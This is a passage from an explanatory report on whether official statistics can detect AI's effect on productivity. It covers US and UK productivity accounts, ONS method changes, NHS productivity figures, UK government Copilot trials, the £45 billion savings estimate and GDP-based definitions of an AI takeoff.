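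Syverson, who later co-wrote the J-curve paper, reached a similar view on different grounds in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how heavily a country used or produced digital technology. The slowdown had cost the United States at least $2.7 trillion a year in output, and published estimates of the internet's value to its users were far smaller. For unmeasured output to explain even a modest part of the gap, the digital industries would have had to grow several times as fast as recorded.

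These findings are a reason for caution about claims that AI's benefits are large but invisible. A free service can matter a great deal to its users and still be small relative to national output. The $92 billion figure for free ChatGPT users is generous and covers the whole world, yet it equals about 3% of the American shortfall that Syverson calculated.

The earlier evidence does not settle the question for AI, because the measurement error could now grow in industries where it used to be small. An hourly-rate index misses little while lawyers and accountants work in much the same way from year to year, but it would miss a large productivity gain if AI halved the hours they need for the same work. They sell much of their work to other businesses, so a large part of the error would shift measured gains between industries without changing GDP. The productivity figures for law or consulting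 could still be badly wrong. The J-curve is also compatible with that evidence, because it concerns the timing of measured growth and does not require a permanent loss of output.

### AI, costs and prices in the US accounts

Highfill and Samuels looked for signs of AI in the figures that BEA already publishes. They ranked 19 sectors by the share of firms that reported using or testing AI in 2022 and called the top quarter AI-intensive. The cut-off was only about 7% of firms. These sectors were information, real estate, professional services, company management and education. They then compared how growth changed in 61 private industries between the period up to 2021 and 2022–2023.

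Total factor productivity in AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, relative to other industries, than earlier trends would predict. For labour productivity, the difference was about 1 point and the statistical evidence was weaker. The AI-intensive industries also used less extra labour and purchased services. When Highfill and Samuels defined the group by AI use in 2018 instead, which added finance and removed education, both productivity effects shrank by more than half and were no longer statistically significant, but the saving in labour remained.

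Highfill and Samuels (2026) examined prices in the same industries in a companion paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*. Relative to prices in the other industries, prices in the AI-intensive group grew about 2 points a year more slowly than their past trend implied, and this held under both definitions. About half of the gap came from a smaller contribution of labour costs. Labour's share of costs also fell in these industries compared with the rest, while the shares of capital and materials rose.

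The simple averages behind these estimates call for some care.

| Average growth per year | Other industries, to 2021 | Other industries, 2022–23 | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.5% | −0.4% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Output prices | 2.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Labour productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew at almost the same rate as before. Nearly all of their measured advantage arose because productivity growth stalled in the other industries. Prices in the AI-intensive group rose faster than in the past, though less than the surging prices elsewhere. The method assumes that events such as the pandemic recovery and subsequent inflation affected both groups equally, which is hard to believe when one includes software and consulting and the other includes farming, mining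 and construction. Highfill and Samuels say that they have not shown cause and effect.

The price result also does not independently confirm the productivity result. These accounts by definition count prices that rise less than input costs as higher total factor productivity, so any error in the price index affects both findings. Professional services are in the AI-intensive group. If the American price index for lawyers still holds hours fixed, it would not fall when an AI system halved the time spent on a case. But if law firms raised their rates slowly for some other reason, the index would rise more slowly, which would raise measured productivity.

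By contrast, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, with a growing effect in recent years. The estimate uses a quarterly index of AI activity built from patents, investment, capital services and data centres. Both studies could be right, because building data centres raises demand for electricity and equipment throughout the economy, while the industries that use AI may hold their own prices down compared with others. To separate these effects, statisticians would need data on how much each industry spends on AI and a price index for AI that holds quality constant. Highfill and Samuels recommend developing both.

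*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that US industries with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth. But a few industries account for most of the rise in US productivity since late 2022, and AI adoption explains little of the overall increase.

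## Checking the inputs, the coverage and the margin of error

Even where statisticians measure output well, a published productivity figure can miss a gain from AI or show one that AI did not cause. Before relying on a figure, a reader should check how the statistics office measured the inputs, whether the series includes the service in question, and how much the estimate is likely to change when better data arrive.

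### Counting hours

For many years the ONS took its figures for UK hours worked from the Labour Force Survey, which asks people how long they worked. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that this approach increasingly overstated average hours, which made growth in output per hour look too low.

*Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK* (ONS, 2026) describes the new method that the ONS adopted for its headline figures in November 2026. The method combines surveys of households and employers with administrative records. It starts from the hours people usually work and adjusts for annual leave, bank holidays, sickness, furlough and overtime.

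The change raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. As Jessop (2026) points out in *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*, it did not add any output, income or tax revenue. People had produced more in each hour but worked fewer hours than previously estimated.

The gap between the two methods has kept growing. According to the ONS, output in the third quarter of 2026 was 7.9% above its 2019 average. Under the new method, hours fell by 0.9% over that period, so output per hour rose by 8.8%. Under the old method, output per hour rose by only 3.4%, which implies that hours rose by about 4%.

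Output per hour grew by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as output rose 2.0% and hours fell 0.5%. That is roughly double the new method's estimate of 1.3% for the 2010s. Compared with the old estimate of 0.7%, growth would seem to have more than tripled, perhaps because of AI. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, warn that mixing the two series can make a difference in measurement look like a change in productivity. The doubling also depends on one quarter. Annual growth was between 1.5% and 1.7% in each of the previous three quarters, and the average since 2019 works out at about 1.2%, slightly less than in the 2010s.

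A separate problem affects output per worker. The Labour Force Survey overstated employment growth in 2024 and 2025 because it became better at finding people with jobs. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, estimate that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 using payroll tax records for the number of employees, but by only 0.3% using the survey.

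The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* argues that a rise in productivity is not an improvement in capability if it happens because labour input stopped growing while output grew slowly. That rule is too strong for AI, because the claims office's whole gain in Case 1 comes from using less labour. But hours can fall for many other reasons, and the ONS attributes most of the decline in average hours since 1997 to shorter usual hours and a changing mix of jobs.

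One test would be whether hours have fallen most, and output has held up, in the industries that use AI most. The ONS plans to publish industry figures on the new basis in March 2027. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles cite a suggestion in the *Financial Times* that AI adoption may partly explain the UK's strong growth in 2026, but that will be hard to test until those figures are out.

### Counting AI as an input

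Output per hour does not count spending on AI as an input, but measures that count all inputs do, such as the ONS series for public services. That series also counts payments to private providers. If a private surgery treated patients for the health service, the government's payment to the surgery would include the cost of its AI tools.

The choice of price index for this spending matters unusually much with AI. Suppose the claims office pays £0.2 million a year for its AI licence for two years, while its £4.0 million of labour and its number of decisions stay the same. In the second year, the supplier replaces the model with a better one at the same price. The office's measured productivity depends on how much of that improvement the index counts as a fall in price.

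| Price index for AI in year 2 | AI input at year 1 prices | All inputs at year 1 prices | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 3%, like consumer prices | £0.19m | £4.19m | +0.1% |
| Falls by half | £0.40m | £4.40m | −4.5% |
| Falls by nine-tenths | £2.00m | £6.00m | −30% |

An index that adjusts for rapid improvement in AI models makes the office appear to use much more AI to do the same work, so its measured productivity falls. That fall reflects real waste if the better model made no difference to the office, but it is misleading if the model prevented mistakes that the activity count leaves out. The index could also be wrong for this office, since a model that is twice as good at mathematics may be no better at reading benefit forms.

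The same index raises the measured output of the AI supplier. If the supplier is domestic and the index falls by half, its value added rises by £0.2 million at year 1 prices and the office's falls by £0.2 million, so GDP doesn't change. If the office imports the system, the volume of AI imports doubles but that of government services stays the same, and GDP falls by £0.2 million. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad could therefore report lower growth if it measured AI prices more carefully.

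Many public bodies probably make the opposite error. NHS England's *NHS productivity growth estimate 2025/26 methodology* adjusts most non-pay spending by general indexes of consumer or retail prices. This rule would presumably cover AI subscriptions, as in the first row of the table, so when a trust's AI improved, its measured input would not rise.

A new price index has already changed estimates for British healthcare. The ONS's *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (2026), published in August, describes a new deflator for payments to private providers such as GP surgeries, dentists and eye specialists. The old deflator, which followed the output of these services, fell by 1.5% in 2024. If payments had risen by 4%, dividing them by the old deflator would have given a 5.6% rise in inputs. Dividing them by an index of providers' costs that also rose by 4% would have given no change.

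The ONS replaced the old deflator with an index of costs. Together with smaller changes, this cut estimated growth in healthcare inputs in 2024 from 5.1% to 4.2% and raised estimated productivity growth from 0.4% to 1.1%. The old method could also have hidden gains from AI, because its deflator followed output and so made measured inputs follow output too. If a surgery had used AI to see 10% more patients with the same staff, its inputs would have appeared to rise by about 10% as well.

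### What a series covers

The best-known US productivity figure covers the nonfarm business sector. To calculate it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics starts from GDP and removes general government, non-profit institutions, the paid staff of private households, the rental value of owner-occupied homes, and farms. It also removes the corresponding hours worked. About three-quarters of GDP remains. The Bureau leaves out most of these activities because it does not think it can compute meaningful productivity figures for them.

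This series would not change if AI doubled the work that every federal and state office could do. It would also leave out gains in many American hospitals and universities, because most are non-profit or government bodies.

| Where AI raises productivity | US nonfarm business series | UK public service productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Government benefits office | Excluded | Included |
| Government hospital | Excluded | Included |
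| Private non-profit hospital | Excluded | Included for care that government funds |
| For-profit hospital | Included | Included for care that government funds |
| Firm that government pays to process claims | Included | Included as part of the public service |
| Public enterprise that sells its services | Included | Excluded |

Including a service in the productivity figures does not guarantee that a gain will appear, since its output may still be measured by its inputs. But the boundary of the US business sector produces some odd results. If a government agency hires a firm that uses AI to process claims in half the time, the gain can appear in the business figures, but it can't if the agency's own staff use AI to do the same. When a non-profit hospital buys an AI system that writes up doctors' notes, the seller's revenue counts as business output, but the time the doctors save does not.

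The UK's headline output per hour covers the whole economy, including public services, so its 2.5% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 is not comparable with the American headline figure. The two countries also measure government differently. Readers interested only in British business could use the ONS market sector series, though it measures output per worker, not per hour.

### Two figures for the health service

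In its August bulletin, the ONS estimated that healthcare productivity in the four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026 was 0.4% higher than in the previous four. It also gave an estimate of 3.4% growth from NHS England, which runs the health service in England. Both figures cover the same twelve months, so timing does not explain the gap. Timing would matter in a comparison of NHS England's figure with the ONS headline for the calendar year 2025.

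In November the ONS revised its figure to 0.6%, which left the gap almost as large.

| April 2025 to March 2026 | Output growth | Input growth | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, UK healthcare | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| NHS England, trusts in England | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

About two-thirds of the gap between the ONS and NHS England estimates comes from differences in inputs. The ONS covers the whole UK and includes family doctors, dentists and other private providers that the health service pays. NHS England covers only its trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances, and community and mental health services. It leaves out high-cost drugs and the cost of treating private patients. NHS England also has more recent spending figures and uses the government's pay awards to remove inflation from the pay bill, whereas the ONS mainly uses employment data. The ONS advises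 against comparing the two estimates directly.

The ONS and NHS England measures would pick up different uses of AI. If family doctors used AI to write up consultations and saw more patients, only the ONS figure could rise. An AI system that planned operations in English hospitals could raise both, but the ONS figure would average the gain with the rest of healthcare. NHS England's measure also excludes redundancy payments, so if a trust replaced staff with AI, it would count the saving in wages but not the cost of dismissing people.

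When a specialist advises a family doctor in writing, the patient may not need a hospital visit. NHS England gives this advice the same weight as a first outpatient appointment, so measured output would rise if AI helped specialists answer more requests. But NHS England's *Productivity plan* calls the measure "relatively simplistic" and says it does not capture effects across sectors. For example, if AI helped hospitals send patients home earlier, the trusts' productivity figure could improve while family doctors and carers had more to do.

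Neither figure adjusts for quality in this period, so neither would show a gain like the one in Case 3. NHS England does not try to adjust for it, and the ONS's quarterly estimates do not account for changes in quality after 2023. According to NHS England, the ONS's quality adjustment added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth before the pandemic.

NHS England's figures can also mislead when compared over time. *NHS Productivity & Finance* (2026), from the Shelford Group, an association of large English teaching hospitals, averages the revised monthly estimates at 3.6% for the year to March 2026 and the provisional ones at 1.9% for April to June. NHS England changed its method between the two periods, so the drop is not good evidence of a slowdown.

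### How large a gain would stand out

In its latest estimates, from November 2026, the ONS estimated that total public service productivity grew 0.5% in 2025, with output up 2.3% and inputs up 1.7%. That left productivity 2.9% below its 2019 level, and healthcare productivity 5.3% below. In August the ONS had estimated growth of 0.9% for 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3% to 3.2%.

| Productivity growth | Earlier in 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | 95% interval in November |
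|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public services, 2024 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | −1.1% to 2.4% |
| All public services, 2025 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% | −1.9% to 2.9% |
| Healthcare, 2024 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% | −2.2% to 5.3% |
| Healthcare, 2025 | – | 1.0% | 1.1% | −3.6% to 5.7% |

The estimate for all services in 2024 was zero at the start of the year, and the ONS raised it to 0.4% when it received new data on spending on residential care and social work. In November the ONS cut the 2025 figure, partly because of similar data and partly because a new deflator for private social care providers raised measured inputs.

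The ONS bases the width of the intervals on how much its quick quarterly method and its fuller annual method differed in the past, excluding 2019 to 2023. The intervals indicate how much an estimate may be revised, but they do not account for errors that both methods share. For example, if both methods treat defence output as equal to defence inputs, no part of the interval reflects a productivity gain from AI in defence.

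The ONS notes that revisions since its 2025 review have been small compared with the intervals. Between its first and annual estimates for 2023, it revised growth in healthcare inputs from 0.1% to 0.2%. But it revised growth in healthcare output, before any quality adjustment, from 0.7% to 2.2%, which implies that estimated productivity growth rose from about 0.6% to 2.0%. Few uses of AI are likely to change the productivity of a whole health service by that much in a year.

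For a gain to stand out, the whole interval should lie above normal growth. Public service productivity grew by 0.7% a year on average in the decade to 2019, and the interval for 2025 extends about 2.4 points on either side of the estimate. AI would therefore have to add about 2.4 points in one year, taking the estimate above about 3.1%. For healthcare, normal growth was 1.3% and the interval extends about 4.7 points each way, so the estimate would have to reach about 6%.

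A real gain of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. AI would have to add about 3.4 points to the growth of all public services, or 6.6 points to healthcare growth, for the gain to have a four-in-five chance of passing.

Nearly 30% of spending goes to services whose output is measured by their inputs, so they cannot show a productivity gain. AI would therefore have to raise productivity in the other services by about 3.4% to add 2.4 points to the total. If the gain came only in healthcare, which is almost 40% of spending, productivity there would have to rise by at least 6%. If it came only in social security administration, which is 1.7% of spending, productivity there would have to more than double. A 25% gain like that of the claims office, across that whole service, would add only about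 0.4 points.

Better evidence takes years to arrive. The ONS published its full annual estimates for 2023 in March 2026, and at that pace its estimates for 2026 would appear in March 2029.

Smaller gains could still become visible if they lasted, and a takeoff that reached public services would show up much sooner. The ONS replaces provisional figures with annual ones, so revision error affects only the latest two years or so. A gain of one point a year would add up to about 5% over five years, while the margin of error for two provisional years together is about three points if their errors are independent. But changes of method can also produce a trend of this size. The new way of counting hours added 0.6 points a year to growth in UK output per hour between 2009 and 2019, or about 6% over the decade.

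## Judging claims that AI has saved time or money in government

A single AI tool will rarely change an official productivity series noticeably, so ministers and officials rely on trials, staff surveys and projections. Much of this evidence is about time. Staff estimate how many minutes a tool saves them each day, and multiplying those minutes by pay and the size of the workforce gives an estimate of the money saved.

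### From minutes to money

A claimed saving is real only if the task takes less time, the minutes saved add up to hours that staff can use, and staff spend those hours providing more or better service. The government must then spend less, or the people who use the service must be better off.

| Step | Evidence it needs | How it often fails |
|---|---|---|
| A task takes fewer minutes | Timings with and without the tool, including checking and correcting | Staff guess, and leave out the checking |
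| Staff have hours to spare | Records of how staff spend whole days | The minutes come in pieces too short to use |
| The public gets more or better service | Counts of finished work and mistakes, compared with similar staff who lack the tool | Nobody counted the work before the tool arrived |
| Spending falls or people are better off | Unit costs that include the tool, and a long follow-up | Nobody leaves the payroll, or the trial ends too soon |

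Civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 reported that it saved them 26 minutes a day. Suppose the 100 caseworkers in the invented claims office report the same. That is 5.9% of a 7.4-hour working day, so a press release would probably put the saving at about £234,000 a year, out of a wage bill of £4.0 million.

Suppose the caseworkers forgot to count 8 minutes a day of checking the system's drafts, and half of the remaining 18 minutes come in pieces too short to use. That leaves 9 usable minutes, about 2% of the day, which is enough for 2,070 more decisions a year. At £40 each, they are worth about £83,000, less than half the £0.2 million cost of the licence. The office still employs everyone, so its spending has gone up by £0.2 million. The system might be worth the money if it also prevented mistakes, but the office would have to have checked a sample of decisions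 to know.

*Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute on social workers who used AI to transcribe their meetings. Some spent much longer than others checking the transcripts. The social workers hoped to spend the time they saved with the people they look after, but some managers implied that they might be given heavier caseloads instead. Heavier caseloads could appear as higher productivity if output is measured by counting activity. Parker warns that they could also lead to stress, resignations and less attention to quality, which would eventually lower productivity.

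Departments often cannot show that AI has saved money because they lack the figures. The Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Government services* (2025) that departments' cost information is high-level and meant mainly for controlling total spending. A department that does not know what a decision cost before AI cannot show that the cost has fallen. The government cannot supply the cost of the technology either. Ministers told a committee in October that their financial systems do not allow them to publish annual figures for spending on digital transformation (UK Parliament, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026).

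Official claims of savings from AI differ in how far they trace the benefits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) gives three examples. The tax authority expected an AI tool that simplifies its guidance to cut related phone calls by 30%, which it could check by counting calls. The review also says that a system that sends drivers' photographs to police at the roadside had saved over 500,000 police hours, but it does not explain what officers did with that time. Finally, it reports that an app that helps to prevent falls among elderly people in south London had cut falls by 25–30% and saved £300,000 a year in ambulance and care costs. This last claim covers both health and spending, but falls could have decreased for other reasons, so figures from a similar area without the app would strengthen the evidence.

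### What the Copilot trials measured

The Government Digital Service, the central unit for technology in government, ran the best-known British trial and reported it in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). It tested Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, with 20,000 employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Several departments also evaluated their own use of the tool.

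| Evaluation | Staff | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 | Three months from 30 September 2024 | Users reported saving 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | Three months from October 2024 | No conclusive evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | October 2024 to March 2025 | Better task efficiency, job satisfaction and perceived quality of work |

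The cross-government sample was large, and the Government Digital Service distributed licences in line with the number of staff in each department. It also collected data on how much people used Copilot, but these data do not show how long the same work would have taken without it. The 26-minute figure is the users' own estimate, and Microsoft describes the trial as a "user perception study". Microsoft also reports that project delivery staff said they saved more than 35 minutes a day, against an average of 25 for all workers, so one group's average may not hold for a group with different jobs.

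People are poor judges of how they spend their time, and a badly designed survey can turn their errors into a bias. Parker criticises studies that ask staff how much time AI saved without letting them say that a task took longer. Suppose half of a tool's users finish 20 minutes sooner each day and the other half take 20 minutes longer because they have to correct its work. The true average saving is zero, but if the lowest answer on the form is "no time saved", the average reported saving is 10 minutes.

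The Department for Business and Trade looked beyond time savings in its evaluation of M365 Copilot, examining risks as well as benefits and which groups of staff might benefit most (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). According to a summary by Resultsense (2025), 72% of users were satisfied, and they found Copilot particularly useful for writing emails and summarising meetings. Its slides and data analysis needed more correction. The department found "no conclusive evidence that time savings led to measurable productivity improvement".

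Copilot may still have had an effect despite that result, because a real gain of this size is hard to detect. Suppose evaluators give a tool to 100 randomly chosen caseworkers and compare them with 100 others, and the number of decisions per caseworker has a standard deviation of 25% of the average. If the tool raises output by 6%, the comparison has only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 270 people in each group. The evaluators could use fewer if they knew how many decisions each person made before the trial. A 25% gain like the one in Case 2 would almost certainly be detected with 100 people in each group.

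Output in most policy jobs is also much harder to count than benefit decisions. A civil servant who drafts a briefing in half the time may use the time saved to write an unnecessary second briefing, or to think harder about the first.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, studied staff in its central offices. Smith reports in *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* that the study combined several research methods. Higher job satisfaction might reduce resignations and so save on recruitment. Perceived quality is the staff's opinion of their own work, and the people who receive it may judge it differently.

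These three evaluations are not independent. The Department for Business and Trade ran its evaluation as part of the cross-government trial, and GeekWire lists the Department for Work and Pensions among the trial's participants. Some of the same staff may therefore appear in more than one evaluation.

The trials are also a poor guide to what AI could save now, because the systems have become much more capable since 2024. An AI agent that does a whole task could save several times more per person than an assistant that drafts part of it. A department can also run a better trial of an agent that handles whole cases, because it can log every case and check a sample for mistakes. The Swedish mammography trial did something similar.

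### The £45 billion estimate

The largest official estimate of potential savings in British government comes from the same 2025 review as the three success stories. The consultancy Bain & Co delivered the review, according to the trade publication The Stack. The review put the gains from fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. AI accounts for only part of that, because the estimate covers digital technology in general.

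A minister gave the breakdown in a written answer in April 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). Its three parts would affect budgets and productivity figures differently.

| Part of the estimate | Amount a year | How spending could fall | Likely effect on official productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks | £36bn | Fewer staff | A rise where the ONS counts activities, none where it measures output by inputs |
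| Moving services online | £4bn | Fewer calls, letters and visits to handle | None, if a cheaper online contact carries a lower cost weight |
| Reducing fraud | £6bn | Lower payments to people who do not qualify | None, except through a quality factor |

Nearly four-fifths of the total is the value of public employees' work. That value becomes money only if departments employ fewer people or avoid hiring more. The minister said a "sizable proportion" of the £45 billion would be cashable, meaning departments would have money left over, but gave no figure. He also said the savings would take substantial investment, which officials were still working out.

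Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that Feryal Clark, then minister for AI, explained the method in a letter to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Officials had analysed central government, the NHS and the police, and scaled up the result to the whole public sector. The written answer described a narrower starting point, the Civil Service plus case studies. Either way, the total assumes that workers officials did not study, such as teachers and home carers, do a similar amount of work that software could take over. That seems unlikely for a carer who spends most of the day washing, dressing and feeding people.

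Clark's letter called the £36 billion a conservative estimate and put the upper bound at £72 billion. Adding the other two parts gives a range of £46 billion to £82 billion, which would be 4% to 7% of a total of roughly £1,150 billion and is probably where the review's percentages come from. Both ends of the range measure potential. Even the low end appears to be a cautious estimate of what would happen if all the projects worked.

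The £45 billion is also a gross figure, because nobody has subtracted the cost of the technology. The review put public spending on technology at £26 billion a year, around 30% below the level of comparable organisations. Closing that gap would cost about £11 billion a year (26 / 0.7 ≈ 37), or a quarter of the £45 billion. The investment needed could be higher or lower, but is unlikely to be small because many systems are old. The review describes caseworkers who have to retype applications for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people, into several separate systems, and an AI assistant that drafts emails would not remove that work.

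Time savings like those in the Copilot trial would fall far short of £36 billion. Even if every public employee saved 5.9% of the working day, and every saved minute was worth its full pay, the public sector's wage bill would have to be about £610 billion to reach that figure, which is more than half of all public spending. The estimate therefore depends on AI and simpler procedures removing whole tasks. Clark's letter put the possible cut in baseline spending at 31%.

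Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but that the result was "a guess". She expected some easy gains early on from automating large tasks that do not depend on old systems, followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%. The consultant Richard Pope, a former civil servant, argued that "AI has become synonymous with savings" even though better design and ordinary software could also save money.

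The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher in its final report, *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), which listed the "supposed" £45 billion under the heading of hype. The committee said such projections undermine the government's credibility, demoralise civil servants and encourage the belief that over-optimism brings rewards.

The government has since produced a narrower estimate. The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, guidance for officials who write business cases, puts potential savings in the Civil Service at £6.3 billion a year. Of this, £1.1 billion is lower costs and £5.2 billion is productivity gains, defined as time savings that free staff for higher-value work. Separating the two is an improvement because it shows only about 17% of the benefit would be money. If the same share applied to the £36 billion, about £6 billion of that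 would be money.

The £5.2 billion figure is doubtful. The £1.1 billion is 5.3% of estimated salaries, which implies total salaries of about £21 billion. Productivity gains of £5.2 billion would therefore be worth a quarter of all civil service pay, about four times the saving that Copilot users reported. The framework also equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, or £1,000 an hour. The hours may be weekly, which would make each worth a more plausible £19.

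Analysts produced the estimate by having a large language model read 200,000 job descriptions. According to Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework*, the model identified more than 1.5 million tasks. Job descriptions list duties but usually don't record how long each one takes. Parker criticises studies that rely on AI to judge which tasks AI can do, often without asking the workers, and recommends testing such projections in real workplaces.

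Outside estimates need the same care. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had earlier put potential savings at up to £40 billion a year with existing technology. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan stated that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the whole economy by 2030. When asked for the evidence, a minister said in October 2026 that the figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's own later estimate is £55–140 billion, with a central figure of £120 billion, and the minister called these estimates "hugely uncertain". The earlier figure is more than three times the central one, though part of the gap may come from different definitions, since the Google-commissioned report estimated "value" and the government estimated value added.

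### Savings booked too early and tools dropped too soon

The UK government soon presented the potential £45 billion as money. A government press release said it would more than pay for every primary school in the country for a year. In a March 2025 speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised "£45 billion savings in efficiency". Neither mentioned that much of it would be time that staff could spend on other work.

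The Treasury was more careful. In April 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the budget forecasts included the £45 billion. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore replied, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that it was a long-term potential benefit. He added that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that produces the official forecasts, is responsible for judging the fiscal effects of policy. Three months later another minister, Darren Jones, gave a similar explanation for leaving the figure out of the government's spending plans.

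Departments work to budgets set in advance, so if a claims office uses time saved by AI to clear a backlog, claimants gain but the government borrows as much as before. Borrowing falls only if the Treasury cuts the office's budget or tax receipts rise, and settling more claims through a free service does little to raise them. A budget forecaster would therefore be right to value the saved staff time at zero until the department's budget falls.

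But budgets can fall before the savings arrive. In his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), Jones also committed every department to at least 5% in "savings and efficiencies" by 2028–29, and said that credible delivery plans supported these targets. Departments can meet the targets in many ways, but some will probably count on AI.

Suppose the claims office loses 5% of its budget, or five caseworkers, because its staff report saving 26 minutes a day. The other 95 must each make about 5% more decisions to keep up. If the reported saving is real and they can use all of it, they will just manage. If they can use only half, they will make about 97,900 decisions, and the backlog will grow by 2,100 claims a year. Statisticians who measured the office's output by its inputs would record a 5% fall in both cases, so their figures would not show whether the backlog was growing.

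Something similar happened with the government's planned digital identity scheme, which is not an AI system. In November 2025 the MP Martin Wrigley told Ian Murray, the digital government minister, that he could see no savings in the scheme's first use, checking people's right to work. Murray cited the £45 billion in response, according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025). He also said savings elsewhere in government would help determine the scheme's overall cost, but he had no figures for the costs or the savings. An estimate for the whole public sector cannot justify one project, because a project that saves nothing could cite the same total.

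The opposite mistake is to reject a useful tool because the measurements show no gain. An official who saw only the 5% fall in measured productivity in Case 3 might cancel the licence, which would save £0.2 million but leave another 9,000 claimants a year with a wrong decision. A department would make a similar mistake if it took the Copilot result from the Department for Business and Trade as proof that AI does not work in offices.

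Good trial design can reduce both risks. The claims service could introduce its system in a randomly chosen half of its offices, log decisions and mistakes in all of them for a year, and leave budgets unchanged until the results arrived. Officials would agree before the trial how large a gain would justify the licence. The Treasury would wait a year for any savings, but would then know whether they existed.

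### A checklist for a claim

- Who measured the saving, and how? A log of finished work is better evidence than a survey, and a survey that could not record lost time is weak evidence of any saving.
- What was the comparison? Look for similar staff without the tool over the same months, and for enough of them to detect a gain of the size claimed.
- Does the saving allow for the time staff spend checking the output and learning the system, and for the cost of the licence?
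- Did the number of completed cases rise, and did mistakes, complaints or appeals change?
- Does the total include people or services outside the trial? If so, ask whether their work resembles that of the people who took part.
- Is it a range or a single number, and by what date should the saving arrive?
- Who paid for the study?
- Which budget is lower as a result? If nobody can name one, the claim is about time or quality, which may still be worth paying for.

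## Looking for an economic takeoff in the statistics

Trials and budgets can show whether AI has paid off in one department. Researchers who want to know whether it is transforming the whole economy mostly watch GDP and productivity, and some define a takeoff by them. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), lists several such definitions to criticise them. The researcher Ajeya Cotra describes transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within one year (growth of 100%). *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year.

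Governments have more ordinary reasons to watch the statistics. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) points out that rich countries depend on income and payroll taxes, so finance ministries need early warning if AI starts to replace much paid work. Central banks use estimates of productivity when they set interest rates.

According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%. The statistics could confirm the larger forecasts more easily than the smaller ones, because the output-equals-inputs convention hides a fixed fraction of growth, and the visible part of a small gain is easy to miss.

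### How much growth the convention hides

Let s be the share of GDP that statisticians measure by its inputs, n the growth of those inputs, and a the true growth of their productivity. Let g be the growth of output in the rest of the economy. Then, approximately,

true growth = (1 − s) × g + s × (n + a)

measured growth = (1 − s) × g + s × n

Measured GDP growth falls short of actual growth by s × a, the cost-measured share of GDP multiplied by the productivity growth that the convention leaves out. If the share is 20% and productivity in those services grows by 3% a year, the shortfall is 0.6 percentage points. If productivity grows by 1%, it is 0.2 points.

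A share of 20% is reasonable for a country that measures all its public services by cost. The US figure is closer to 14%, and the UK figure is about 7% because the ONS measures roughly two-thirds of public services by counting activities.

| True productivity growth in cost-measured services | Growth hidden, UK (7% of GDP) | Growth hidden, US (14%) | Growth hidden at 20% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
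| 1% | 0.07 points | 0.14 points | 0.2 points |
| 3% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 0.7 points | 1.4 points | 2 points |
| 30% | 2.1 points | 4.2 points | 6 points |

A shortfall of 0.6 points is no larger than the ONS's revision to its estimate of British productivity growth in the 2010s when it began counting hours differently, so an economist could easily miss a gain of that size. But if productivity in the whole economy grew by 30% a year and inputs stayed the same, measured growth would still be 24%, which nobody could mistake for normal growth.

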